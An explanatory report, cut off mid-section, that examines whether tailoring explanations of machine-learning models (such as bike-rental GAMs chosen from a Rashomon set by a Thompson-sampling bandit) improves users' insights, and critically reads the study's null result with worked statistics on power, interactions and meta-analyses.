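# Personalised explanations of machine-learning models: whether they improve the insights users draw, and how to read a null result

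## Explanations, tailoring and insight: the terms needed

A machine-learning model learns patterns from past data and uses them to predict new cases, such as how many bicycles people in a city will rent next Tuesday morning. An explanation of the model shows how its inputs lead to its predictions. It may be a chart, a list of the most influential inputs or a few sentences of text, and in most systems every user sees the same one. A personalised, or tailored, explanation is one whose form, detail or order a system chooses for the individual user. People who build such systems assume that users will then understand the model better and draw better conclusions from it, an assumption this report examines.

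*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far. The study had 108 participants and found no significant difference in quality between the insights that users of tailored and untailored models wrote down. A null result like this may mean that tailoring has no effect on insight, or only that the experiment could not detect one.

An insight here is a conclusion that a user draws from an explanation, such as "commuters empty the stations before nine, so move bicycles there overnight". Its quality is whatever a stated scoring rubric or test measures.

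### Models people can read and explanations added afterwards

Some models, such as a short set of rules or a weighted sum of a few inputs, are simple enough that a person can see how they reach a prediction by looking at the model itself. Researchers call these models intrinsically interpretable. Deep neural networks and other "black boxes" combine their inputs in too many steps for anyone to follow, so a second method has to produce an explanation after training. This is usually called a post-hoc explanation. One common method is to alter the inputs, observe how the output changes, and report which inputs mattered.

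A post-hoc explanation approximates the model, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, a proposal for simpler readable models, warns that it can differ substantially from what the model actually does. Tailoring can widen the gap. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, give the example of an image model that recognises a bird mainly by its body. A user who tells birds apart by their heads might welcome a heat map that emphasises the eyes and beak, but the map would misdescribe the model if the model would not reach the same answer from the head.

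A readable model doesn't have this problem, because the display is the model. But this also means the designer can change little beyond layout and colour without changing the model too.

### A generalised additive model of bike rentals

A generalised additive model (GAM) is a readable model whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, a feature being a single input such as temperature. Some GAMs also have terms for pairs of features. A small one for hourly bike rentals might look like this:

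rentals = baseline + f(hour of day) + g(temperature) + h(hour of day, workday or not)

The training software learns f, g and h from past records. A user can view f and g as line charts and h as a grid of colours. The hour curve f would have peaks at rush hour. The temperature curve g would climb, flatten and then drop on very hot days, as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *GLM, GAM and more* describes for bike rentals. The pair term h corrects the hour curve for the kind of day. With invented numbers, the sum for eight in the morning at 20 degrees is as follows.

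| Part of the model | Tuesday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 190 | 190 |
| Hour curve at 8:00 | +150 | +150 |
| Temperature curve at 20 °C | +40 | +40 |
| Pair term, 8:00 and type of day | +90 | −230 |
| Predicted rentals | 470 | 150 |

Without the pair term, the model would predict 380 rentals on both days, too few for the commuters and far too many for the weekend. On a standard bike-sharing dataset, Koike measured a typical error (root-mean-square error, which weights big misses more heavily) of about 142 rentals for a plain linear model, about 100 for GAMs without pair terms, and about 49 for the best GAM with them. The effect of temperature also depends on the type of day. In the textbook's linear model of daily rentals, each extra degree adds about 75 rentals on a day off but only about 40 on a workday, perhaps because people cycle to work whatever the weather.

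### The Rashomon set

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that predict about equally well on a dataset but describe it differently. The researcher decides how much less accurate a model can be and still belong to the set.

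The set makes it feasible for a designer to tailor a readable model. The designer trains many versions, discards those that predict too poorly, and chooses among the rest by what suits the user. Rosenberger and colleagues did this with bike-rental GAMs. They varied which features the model left out, how many pair terms it had, how finely its curves could bend, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed had to run in one direction only. This gave them 92 GAMs, each accounting for at least 83% of the variation in rentals (R² ≥ 0.83). The simplest displays had coarse curves, two features missing and a single pair term. The fullest had all five features, three pair terms and curves with up to 256 steps. A user could get either kind with little loss of accuracy.

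This freedom has limits. All 92 models kept at least one pair term, and given how much pair terms contributed in Koike's measurements, a model with none might well have fallen outside the set. Simplicity can also reduce accuracy. Koike's own model, which allows only smooth single-peaked shapes for its pair terms, had an error of about 66 on the bike data, lower than the GAMs without pair terms but higher than the GAMs with free-form pair terms.

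Users can also learn different things from equally accurate models. Suppose the designer forces the temperature curve to rise all the way. If very hot hours are rare in the records, overall accuracy will barely fall. But a manager who looks at that curve will not learn that rentals fall in a heatwave, while a colleague with another model from the same set will, even though each curve is faithful to its own model.

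### What a designer can tailor

Schneider and Handali sort the adjustable properties of an explanation under three headings: complexity, decision information and presentation.

The complexity of an explanation is its size, which includes the number of features, the length of a rule, the depth of a decision tree and the number of relationships between features. More complex explanations may suit people who know more and are willing to spend longer on them. Experts in a field may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, so simpler explanations are not always better received.

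The choice of decision information determines which features, relationships or examples a user sees. Schneider and Handali imagine a diagnostic system that explains a diagnosis by showing similar past patients. For a paediatrician, it could select children over adults from its records.

Presentation covers the outward form, for example numbers or colours to show intensity, and plain sentences or logical expressions to state a rule.

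In the bike-rental GAM, coarser curves and fewer pair terms reduce complexity. Putting the temperature curve first for a planner who worries about the weather changes the decision information, and replacing the colour grid with a sentence changes the presentation. The headings overlap a little, since leaving out wind speed both shrinks the explanation and changes which information it includes. A designer can reorder or redraw the curves without changing the model, but actually reducing complexity usually requires a different model from the Rashomon set.

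### The statistics of a comparison

Suppose 100 people take a ten-point test of how well they understand the bike-rental model. Half of them, picked at random, have seen explanation A, and the rest explanation B. The mean is the average score, say 6.5 for A and 6.0 for B. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. If it is 2 points and the scores have the usual bell shape, about two thirds of each group will score within 2 points of its mean.

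Half a point means little to someone who does not know the test, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation. The result, here 0.25, is a standardised effect size, which lets them compare experiments that used different tests. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although whether a small effect is worth having depends on the use.

With 50 people in a group, chance can shift the observed difference considerably. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3 points, so it includes both zero and an advantage for A of more than one point.

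The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large, in either direction, if A and B were equally good. Here it is about 0.21. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this is a null result. This does not mean there is a 21% chance that A and B are equal, nor does it show that they are equal. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every difference large enough to matter.

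Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if a true effect of a given size exists. For a true effect of 0.25, an experiment with two groups of 50 people has a power of about 24%, so roughly three in four such experiments would miss the effect. Reaching the usual 80% would require about 250 people in each group.

The example has a between-subjects design, in which each person sees one explanation and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both explanations and the researchers compare that person's two scores. This removes much of the noise caused by some people being better at the test. If the two scores correlate moderately (0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), researchers need only about 130 people in all to detect a difference that would take 500 in a between-subjects design. The drawback is that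 people carry over what they learn from the first explanation to the second, which is a serious problem in an experiment about understanding.

### Average effects, and why tailoring was expected to help

In this field, a standardised effect of 0.25 would be a good result. Three meta-analyses have pooled experiments on explanations, averaging their results and giving more weight to the more precise studies. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from nine articles. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, had 14, and Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, had 27. All three looked at between-subjects experiments in which people made decisions with a right answer, and made the same two comparisons.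 The table gives standardised effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals.

| Meta-analysis | Prediction plus explanation, against no help | Prediction plus explanation, against prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 [0.39, 0.79] | 0.07 [−0.15, 0.30] |
| Haag, 2024 | 0.48 [0.21, 0.75] | 0.09 [−0.01, 0.18] |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 [0.28, 0.76] | 0.09 [0.01, 0.16] |

People do clearly better with AI support than without it, but nearly all of the gain comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. The estimate in the last column hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, but it went from null to significant because the number of participants rose from about 1,000 to about 7,700. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably. Even 0.09 may be too high, because in the 2026 analysis the studies with a low risk of bias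 averaged 0.05, while those with a high risk averaged 0.28.

These figures measure the accuracy of decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about insight. Haag's 2026 analysis left out experiments that asked people to predict what the model would do, and those experiments arguably come closer to testing understanding.

Results vary widely between experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that, in a manufacturing task, experts who saw heat maps had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who saw only predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model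 made people rely on the AI more without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate.

One proposed reason for this is that users differ. If a chart raises half the users' scores by 0.4 standard deviations and lowers the other half's by the same amount, the average effect is zero, but a system that shows the chart only to the people it helps will improve scores. If the chart gives everybody the same 0.09, tailoring who sees it adds nothing. When a study reports only group averages, readers cannot tell which case applies.

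Many researchers have supported tailoring explanations. Haag suggested in 2024 that effective support might need closer tailoring to the user and the case. Earlier experiments had found that explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice, and *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) raises the possibility that those explanations did not suit the participants. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that the level of detail must match the reader's expertise, because an engineer and a road-safety manager ask different questions about the same chart. New systems still start from this premise, including *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites explanations in response to each user's feedback.

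Some evidence supports tailoring. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites research in which lay users interpreted the same explanations much less accurately than experts did. This shows that people differ in how well they read an explanation, but not that they need different explanations. The lay users might have done worse with every format, and the same format might have been best for both groups. The paper also quotes an interviewee in the care sector who said that people put up with detail on quiet evening shifts but "during busy times, users only want the bottom line". If so, the right explanation depends on how busy the user is as much as on who the user is.

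Factors other than differences between users may determine whether an explanation helps. Haag's 2026 analysis favours the fit between the explanation and the task, in which case a designer should tailor the display to the task and could give everyone who does it the same one. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, point to feedback. They re-analysed 74 studies and compared the performance of people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When participants got explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse (−0.31). When they got both, it tended to do better (0.30, though the interval includes zero). Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so the pattern may have other causes. If feedback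 is the cause, many explanations failed because users could not learn when to trust the model, and a better-fitting chart would not have solved that problem.

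## The bike-sharing experiment that found no difference in insight quality

Rosenberger and five colleagues, from the universities of Regensburg and Ulm and TU Dresden, studied what happens when a system tailors a readable model to each user. They tested whether users end up with different models or converge on the same one, and whether the tailoring makes the model easier to interpret. They presented the results at the European Conference on Information Systems in 2025. Users did end up with different models, but their insights were no better than those of other users, and they thought no more highly of the models.

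### Participants and task

Participants played resource managers at CityRide, an invented bike-rental company, and had to use a GAM to draw conclusions the company could act on. The researchers trained the models on one year of rental records with five features: time, temperature, wind speed, weekday, and whether the day was a workday. They varied four settings to produce different versions of the model.

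| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Features left out | none; weekday; wind speed; both |
| Number of pair terms | 1; 2; 3 |
| Maximum number of steps in a curve | 8; 16; 256 |
| Curves forced to run in one direction | none; temperature; wind speed; both |

These options give 144 combinations, but some make no sense, such as forcing the direction of a wind-speed curve in a model that leaves out wind speed. Removing the overlaps left 92 configurations, all with an R² of at least 0.83. Anyone repeating the study should ask the authors whether models could omit weekday, as in their list of settings, or workday, as in their text.

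The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and required at least two years of management experience. Three quarters of the final sample had at least five years. Participants earned £9 an hour and could earn a £3 bonus for good insights. After the researchers excluded six people who failed attention checks and six who took longer than an hour, 108 participants remained, 53 in the tailored group and 55 in the control group. The groups were similar in gender and experience. The average age was 45.5 in the tailored group and 41.9 in the control group, a difference that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.074).

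The experiment had a between-subjects design and three phases. First, a tutorial used a related example to teach participants to read the curves and colour grids and turn them into insights. Participants then explored a series of GAMs and rated how helpful each one was for generating insights, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). For the tailored group, an algorithm used these ratings to choose a final model, while the control group received one at random. In the last phase, participants wrote five insights with their final model, rated its helpfulness, and answered questions about its usefulness, ease of use and the mental effort it took.

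The control participants had also seen several displays of the same rental data before they wrote anything. They may have learned about the commuter peaks from an earlier model, in which case they could write about those peaks even if their final model suited them badly.

### How the algorithm chose a model for each user

The method comes from *Exploring XAI Users' Needs* (Schröppel and Förster, 2024), which used it to adjust post-hoc explanations in an image-classification task. A user study in that paper suggested that the tailored explanations were more effective than explanations designed for users in general. To apply the method to GAMs, Rosenberger and colleagues limited the choice to models in the Rashomon set, which they had trained beforehand.

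A user can rate only some of the 92 models. Choosing which ones is what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide their coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also has a description of the options or the situation, so a result for one option gives information about similar ones.

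Here the four settings describe each model, and they have 14 possible values in total (4 + 3 + 3 + 4). For each user, the algorithm keeps a separate weight for each value, which estimates how much that value adds to the user's approval. If a user approves of a model with three pair terms, that user's estimated approval rises for every other model with three pair terms.

A weight is a probability distribution, with a mean for the current best guess and a variance for the uncertainty around it. Before the first rating, every weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so the algorithm starts with no preference for any setting. Rosenberger and colleagues do not print their update formulas. In the standard linear version, which *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) lays out, each round would go as follows:

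1. The algorithm draws one random number from the distribution of each weight.
2. It adds up the four numbers that belong to each model and shows the user the model with the highest total.
3. The user rates the model from 1 to 7.
4. The algorithm turns a rating above a fixed cut-off into +1 and a rating below it into −1.
5. It updates the weights and returns to the first step.

The researchers used a pilot study with 30 people to set the cut-off and the starting variance. Reducing the seven-point scale to two points loses information, because the algorithm treats a user's favourite model the same as one that only just passed.

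The random draw in the first step is called Thompson sampling. Weights with a large variance sometimes produce a high number, so the algorithm still tries settings that the user has rarely seen. If it always showed the model with the best average so far, an early lucky rating could permanently shut out better models. As the variance shrinks, the algorithm more often chooses settings that the user has liked.

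#### A worked update

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single weight. This is a simplification: it ignores the other three weights behind each rating and treats the rating as the weight plus random noise with a variance of 1. The rule uses precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

new precision = old precision + 1

new mean = (old precision × old mean + rating) ÷ new precision

The starting variance of 0.5 means a precision of 2. A first positive rating raises the precision to 3, so the variance becomes 1/3, or 0.33. The mean becomes (2 × 0 + 1) ÷ 3, also 0.33. The next two rows of the table below are calculated in the same way.

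| Ratings so far | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One positive | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two positive | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two positive, one negative | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose a user has given two positive ratings to models with three pair terms and has not yet seen a model with one pair term. The weight for three pair terms has a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.25, while the weight for one pair term still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.50. The random draw for one pair term will be the higher of the two about 28% of the time, so the algorithm still has a fair chance of trying it.

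In practice, each rating applies to four weights at once and doesn't identify which setting the user liked. If the update splits the credit equally among the weights, the first positive rating moves each mean only to about 0.17. Distinguishing a preference for fine curves from a preference for many features takes several ratings of different combinations.

*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gave the first theoretical guarantee for this kind of method. It proved that the total reward lost by not always making the best choice grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This is reassuring for a website with millions of visits, but of little use for one person who rates models for part of an hour.

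### What the ratings showed

Rosenberger and colleagues first checked whether the algorithm had converged. The variance of the weights fell steadily for nearly all users, and settings with more positive ratings ended with higher mean weights. This confirms that the software worked as intended, but it is little evidence about users. In the simplified update above, the variance falls by the same amount whether a rating is positive or negative, so it would also fall for someone who rated at random.

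Their next check was meant to address that possibility. For each user and each value of a setting, they calculated an information gain, which is 1 minus the Shannon entropy of the ratings. Entropy measures how unpredictable the ratings are. If a user gave only positive or only negative ratings to models with three pair terms, the entropy is 0 and the information gain is 1. If the ratings split evenly, the gain is 0, and three positives with one negative give about 0.19. The average gain was above zero, which the authors took as evidence that users could tell the models apart.

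The measure has two weaknesses. A user who approved of every model would score a perfect 1 for every setting without distinguishing between the models. Having few ratings also inflates the score. Four tosses of a fair coin have an average information gain of about 0.22, because they sometimes all land the same way. A better benchmark would come from shuffling each user's ratings among the models that user saw and recalculating the gain.

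The pattern of likes and dislikes is more informative. For most values of a setting, some users were consistently positive and others consistently negative. Almost everyone disliked models in which only the wind-speed curve had to run in one direction. When the temperature curve had to as well, some users were consistently in favour and others consistently against. This is odd, since both kinds of model restrict the wind-speed curve in the same way. Users may have cared about the shape of the temperature curve, or the models they happened to see may have differed in other ways.

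By the end, the algorithm had assigned 44 different configurations to the 53 people in the tailored group. The authors conclude that no single model suits everyone, although choosing at random from 92 models would also spread people across many of them.

### Insight quality and users' opinions

The researchers scored each insight from 0 to 2 on how specific it was, how well it connected to the business context, and how many variables it combined, for a maximum of six points. The best insights named the hours of the morning and evening peaks and linked them to commuting. Weaker ones noted only that rentals were "busiest on Friday and Saturday".

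| Measure | Tailored | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight quality, out of 6 | 1.82 (SD 1.24) | 1.88 (SD 1.20) | 0.659 |
| Perceived usefulness, out of 7 | 5.98 | 5.97 | 0.863 |

The tailored group scored 0.06 points lower, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. These averages give no sign of a benefit that a slightly larger sample would have made significant.

However, the test behind the first p-value wrongly treats insights by the same person as independent. Its reported 531 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many scores go into a test, show that the researchers compared more than 500 individual insights rather than 108 personal averages. A careful writer tends to do well on all five of their insights, so treating them as independent usually makes a result look more certain than it is. Correcting the error would be unlikely to make this difference significant,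 but it would leave more uncertainty about the size of the true difference. The standard deviations in the table also seem to describe the spread of scores for individual insights, which will be wider than the spread of people's averages.

#### One significant result among the three dimensions

The authors also compared the groups on each dimension separately, with two kinds of test. A chi-square test checks for any difference in how the scores are distributed over 0, 1 and 2. A Mann-Whitney test ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

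| Dimension | Chi-square test | Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | p = 0.327 | p = 0.641 |
| Connection to business context | p = 0.043 | p = 0.162 |
| Complexity | p = 0.794 | p = 0.895 |

The two results for business context can both be right. If one group mostly scores 1 and the other has many 0s and many 2s, the distributions differ clearly, but neither group is better overall. The null Mann-Whitney result is more relevant because tailoring is meant to improve insights.

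The chi-square result is also weak evidence. If tailoring had no effect, three independent tests would still produce at least one p-value under 0.05 about 14% of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.017 here, and the p-value of 0.043 is above that. These tests, too, appear to treat every insight as independent. To test whether tailoring changes how people use business context, a researcher would need to name that outcome in advance and use new participants.

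#### The helpfulness ratings

Ease of use (p = 0.673) and mental effort (p = 0.978) did not differ significantly between the groups either. Perceived helpfulness came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.053), but Rosenberger and colleagues do not state which group gave the higher ratings. One group did tend to rate helpfulness higher, because the test statistic was 1,761 and would have been about 1,458 otherwise. Which group it was can't be determined from the statistic, because they do not say which group it was calculated for.

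The direction of the difference in helpfulness ratings matters more than it does for any other outcome, because the algorithm was designed to increase helpfulness. If the tailored group gave the higher ratings, the algorithm probably found models that people liked, but liking them did not lead to better insights. If the control group did, the tailoring may have failed, and we would learn little from the experiment about what successful tailoring can do. A table of average ratings by group would show which group gave the higher ratings.

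The abstract in the conference record doesn't mention insight quality. It reports that people in both groups found the models easy to interpret and felt they understood them well. This is consistent with the questionnaires but not with the insight scores, since both groups earned less than a third of the available points.

### How the authors explain the result

Rosenberger and colleagues offer two main explanations for the null result. The models that people preferred may have differed too little to affect their insights, or the fit between model and user may not determine how good an insight is. They also suggest that the task may have been too simple and the participants too experienced, and note that most insights just described the plots.

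#### Were the models too similar?

Earlier work by some of the same researchers makes this doubtful, at least for the extremes. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that GAM curves demanded, on a scale from 1 to 9. They used 144 curves and removed all labels that would reveal the subject. The number of kinks, meaning peaks and dips, accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings, according to this formula:

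effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Because of the logarithm, each extra kink adds less to the predicted effort than the one before. A curve with 4 kinks has a predicted effort of 3.9, one with 6 kinks 4.4, and one with 50 kinks 7.1. In the bike-rental experiment, a curve with eight steps could have at most six kinks, whereas a curve with up to 256 steps could have dozens. In a preliminary analysis in the 2024 study, more people misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort, so the differences may not be only a matter of opinion.

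The comparison between the tailored and control groups cannot show whether such differences affect insight, because both groups used a mixture of simple and complex models. Even if simple models produced far better insights, the group averages would be about equal as long as both groups had similar shares of simple models. The control group offers a better test, because chance decided which model each of its 55 members used. The researchers could compare the insights of controls who had coarse curves with those of controls who had fine ones, but they do not report this. With about 27 people on each side, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

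#### Does the fit between model and user matter?

The 2024 study gives some support to the idea that fit matters less than expected. When participants chose which of two curves took more effort to read, the average ratings predicted their choice 80% of the time, so people largely agreed on which curves were hard. If the same holds for insight, a designer could choose one clear display for everyone with little loss of insight. But effort and insight differ, and someone may prefer a harder chart that contains more information.

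#### Was the task too easy, or were the participants too skilled?

The authors infer that the task was easy from the high ratings for usefulness and the similar results in both groups. The model's five familiar features do make it easy to understand, and most adults can guess that rentals peak when people travel to work. A participant could write a reasonable insight about commuters after barely looking at the curve, whichever model was on the screen. The low insight scores are harder to explain if the task was easy, unless participants found it so easy that they wrote only obvious insights.

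Rosenberger and colleagues selected people for management experience, which is not the same as being good with graphs, and relied on a tutorial to bring everyone up to standard. In the 2024 study, Kruschel and colleagues admitted only people who answered all five questions of a line-graph test correctly, and 26 of their 83 recruits failed. Some of the managers in Rosenberger and colleagues' study may have struggled with every version of the model, while others may have been able to read any of them. Rosenberger and colleagues recommend that future studies examine whether graph skills and knowledge of the field affect which models people prefer and how well those models work.

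#### Did the insights measure understanding?

The most serious stated limit may be that most insights only described the plots. Nearly every model in the set shows when rentals peak, so any of them gives a participant something to describe. Tailoring could have helped participants understand, for example, how temperature and type of day interact, but the scores would barely have reflected this if participants did not write about it. The authors propose more direct measures of interpretability and recommend checking how well different scorers agree.

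The researchers also note that the study covered one type of model and one subject area, in a single online session, and that people's preferences might change with longer use. They add that training many versions of a model can require a lot of computation when the dataset is large.

The results do not establish the paper's conclusion that GAMs in the Rashomon set "maintain consistent interpretability across different configurations". The experiment compared two ways of assigning configurations and found no significant difference, but it did not compare the configurations with one another or include an equivalence test.

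### A related experiment in 2026

The group does not seem to have repeated the tailoring experiment. As of May 2026, no later study of tailored models appeared on KIT's page on Maximilian Förster, Ulm University's page on Philipp Schröppel or the University of Regensburg's 2026 publication list for Mathias Kraus's research group.

Four of the six authors took part in a new experiment with the same bike-sharing data and the same type of model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of help with reading a GAM. One group could question a chatbot built on a language model, while the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Everyone saw the same model and curves, so the experiment did not test tailored models, although a chatbot adapts its answers to what each user asks.

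The design deals with two of the problems above. Participants made predictions and answered questions with known correct answers, instead of writing free-form insights for someone to score. They also couldn't rely on common sense about bicycles alone, because the researchers had trained the model on a reduced sample so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals each time. They then predicted new cases without feedback or help, and answered eight questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it goes wrong.

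| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed answers | Point of comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of participants' predictions, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone | 0.64 |
| Correct answers about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing | 0.63 |
| Correct answers about the model's mistakes | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing | 0.55 |

Participants clearly beat the model and did better than guessing on both sets of questions, so these measures could detect learning. Average scores also left plenty of room for one kind of help to do better. Even so, the two groups hardly differed. The proposed explanations are that the task may have been too simple, the GAM may already have been clear enough without more help, and participants may have used the chatbot too little.

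With only 42 participants, the study is weak evidence that the two kinds of help are equally good. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect that a much larger sample would change the result substantially, because the observed effect was small, but the observed effect in a sample this size can be far from the true one. If the groups were about equal in size, an experiment like this would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation roughly two times out of three.

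It is also unclear why participants beat the model. They had the curves, some form of help, and feedback on 16 cases. The feedback alone might have taught them to correct the model's errors. The researchers call these results preliminary. In the full study, they plan to vary the curves, the help and the feedback separately, and to include a group that gets no help.

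## Checking whether users differ in which explanation helps them

Tailoring can improve insights only if different people do best with different forms of explanation. Anyone planning to test tailoring should therefore find out early how much users differ, because those differences limit how much tailoring can help.

### The most that tailoring can gain

Suppose a system always gives each user the form with which that user scores highest. Its advantage over the best fixed design is:

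value of tailoring = average of each user's best score − average score with the best single form

The value is never negative, since nobody scores lower with their own best form than with the common one. It is zero if one form is best for everybody. Here is an example with invented insight scores.

| Users | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 40% of users | 2.4 | 2.8 |
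| Average of all users | 2.76 | 2.68 |

Form A is the best single form, with an average of 2.76. Perfect matching would give an average of 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 2.92, so tailoring can raise the average by at most 0.16 points. The 40% of users who do better with another form would gain 0.4 points each, but the average gain is much smaller because the other 60% would have seen A anyway.

Real systems also give some users the wrong form. If the system picks the right form for 75% of the users in each group, three quarters of the smaller group gain 0.4 points, but a quarter of the larger group lose 0.4. The average is then 2.82, which is 0.06 better than showing A to everyone. At 60%, tailoring gives no gain, and below that users would do better without it. So a tailored system can produce a null result even when users differ, because it sorts them badly.

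Giving each person both forms of explanation and keeping the higher of their two scores overstates the value of tailoring, because the higher score is partly luck. If the two forms were equally good for everyone and scores varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher scores would still average 0.56 points above the mean for either form. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of questions to decide which form suits a person and a fresh set to measure how well that person does with it.

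### Crossover interactions and the learning-styles test

An interaction, in statistics, means that the size of one effect depends on something else. Here the difference between two forms depends on the user. Many interactions give no reason to tailor. Suppose experts score 3.4 with form A and 2.6 with form B, while novices score 2.6 and 2.5. Form A helps the experts eight times as much, yet everyone should get A and the value of tailoring is zero. It becomes positive only with a crossover interaction, in which one form is better for some users and another form is better for others. (Cost can be an exception. If A took twice as long to read, a designer might reasonably spare the novices a chart that gains them 0.1 points.)

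Education researchers have already debated a similar question about learning styles. Many teachers believe that students learn best in different ways, some from pictures and others from words, for example, and that teaching should match each student's style. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what evidence would justify this practice. Researchers would have to sort students by style, randomly assign students of each style to different teaching methods and give everyone the same final test. The best method for one style would then have to differ from the best method for another.

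Pashler and colleagues found ample evidence that people have preferences about how they receive information and differ in specific aptitudes, but virtually no evidence of the crossover. Very few studies in the enormous literature had used a design that could reveal one, and several of those contradicted the idea that teaching should match the student's preferred format. Pashler and colleagues did not rule out every version of the theory, since many had never been properly tested. They also considered it undeniable that the best teaching depends on what a student already knows. Their findings are therefore more encouraging for tailoring explanations to users' expertise than to their preferences.

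In the bike-rental experiment, some users consistently liked a model setting that others consistently disliked. Learning-styles research already had plenty of this kind of evidence, which shows that users prefer different models but not that different models help them write better insights. To test that, the researchers would have to group users by the kind of model the algorithm picks for them, then randomly give some people in each group the kind picked for another group. The results would support tailoring if each group wrote better insights with its own kind.

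### Why interactions need large samples

To estimate an average effect, a researcher compares one half of the sample with the other. To estimate an interaction, the researcher has to compare two differences, each of which comes from only half the sample. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out the consequence for an experiment with N people in four equal cells, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores:

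standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

standard error of the interaction = 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. With two groups of equal size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times the sample. Often the interaction is smaller. If a treatment adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, which needs 16 times the sample. An experiment with 80% power for the average effect has only about 10% power for this interaction. When the interaction does come out significant, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

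The factor of 16 doesn't apply to crossovers, because effects in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. In the example with forms A and B, A's average advantage is only 0.08 points, but the two groups differ by 0.8 points in how much A helps them. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a between-subjects experiment would need about 200 people to detect that difference with 80% power. But a significant interaction could also mean that A is much better for one group and slightly better for the other, so confirming that the smaller group does better with B would take about 490 people.

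Even that assumes the researcher knows who belongs to which group. If a questionnaire sorts only 75% of people correctly, the group it labels as suited to B will include many who do better with A, and B's advantage in that group will shrink from 0.4 points to 0.13. Confirming this smaller advantage would take about 3,900 people. Showing each person both forms would reduce the number of people needed, but seeing the first form would have some effect on how they do with the second. An experiment with 108 people, as many as in the bike-rental study, could reliably detect an interaction only if the effects in two equal groups differed by at least about 1.1 standard deviations.

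Small studies still report interactions. The statistics blog Data Colada suggests the most likely reason is that researchers split their participants in one way after another until something becomes significant. It also describes a common error, which is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one but not in the other. An effect with p = 0.04 in one group and p = 0.06 in the other may be almost the same size in both.

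### Three chart types and 546 people

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, ran an experiment that comes close to the learning-styles test. SHAP is a widely used method that divides a single prediction among the features. Their contributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the model's average one. The researchers compared three ways of drawing the contributions for a model that predicts house prices in Boston:

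- A bar chart gives each feature a separate bar, which points right if the feature raises the price and left if it lowers it.
- A waterfall plot sets the bars end to end, so that a reader can follow the sum from the average price to the predicted one.
- A force plot puts everything on one line, with the features that raise the price pushing against those that lower it.

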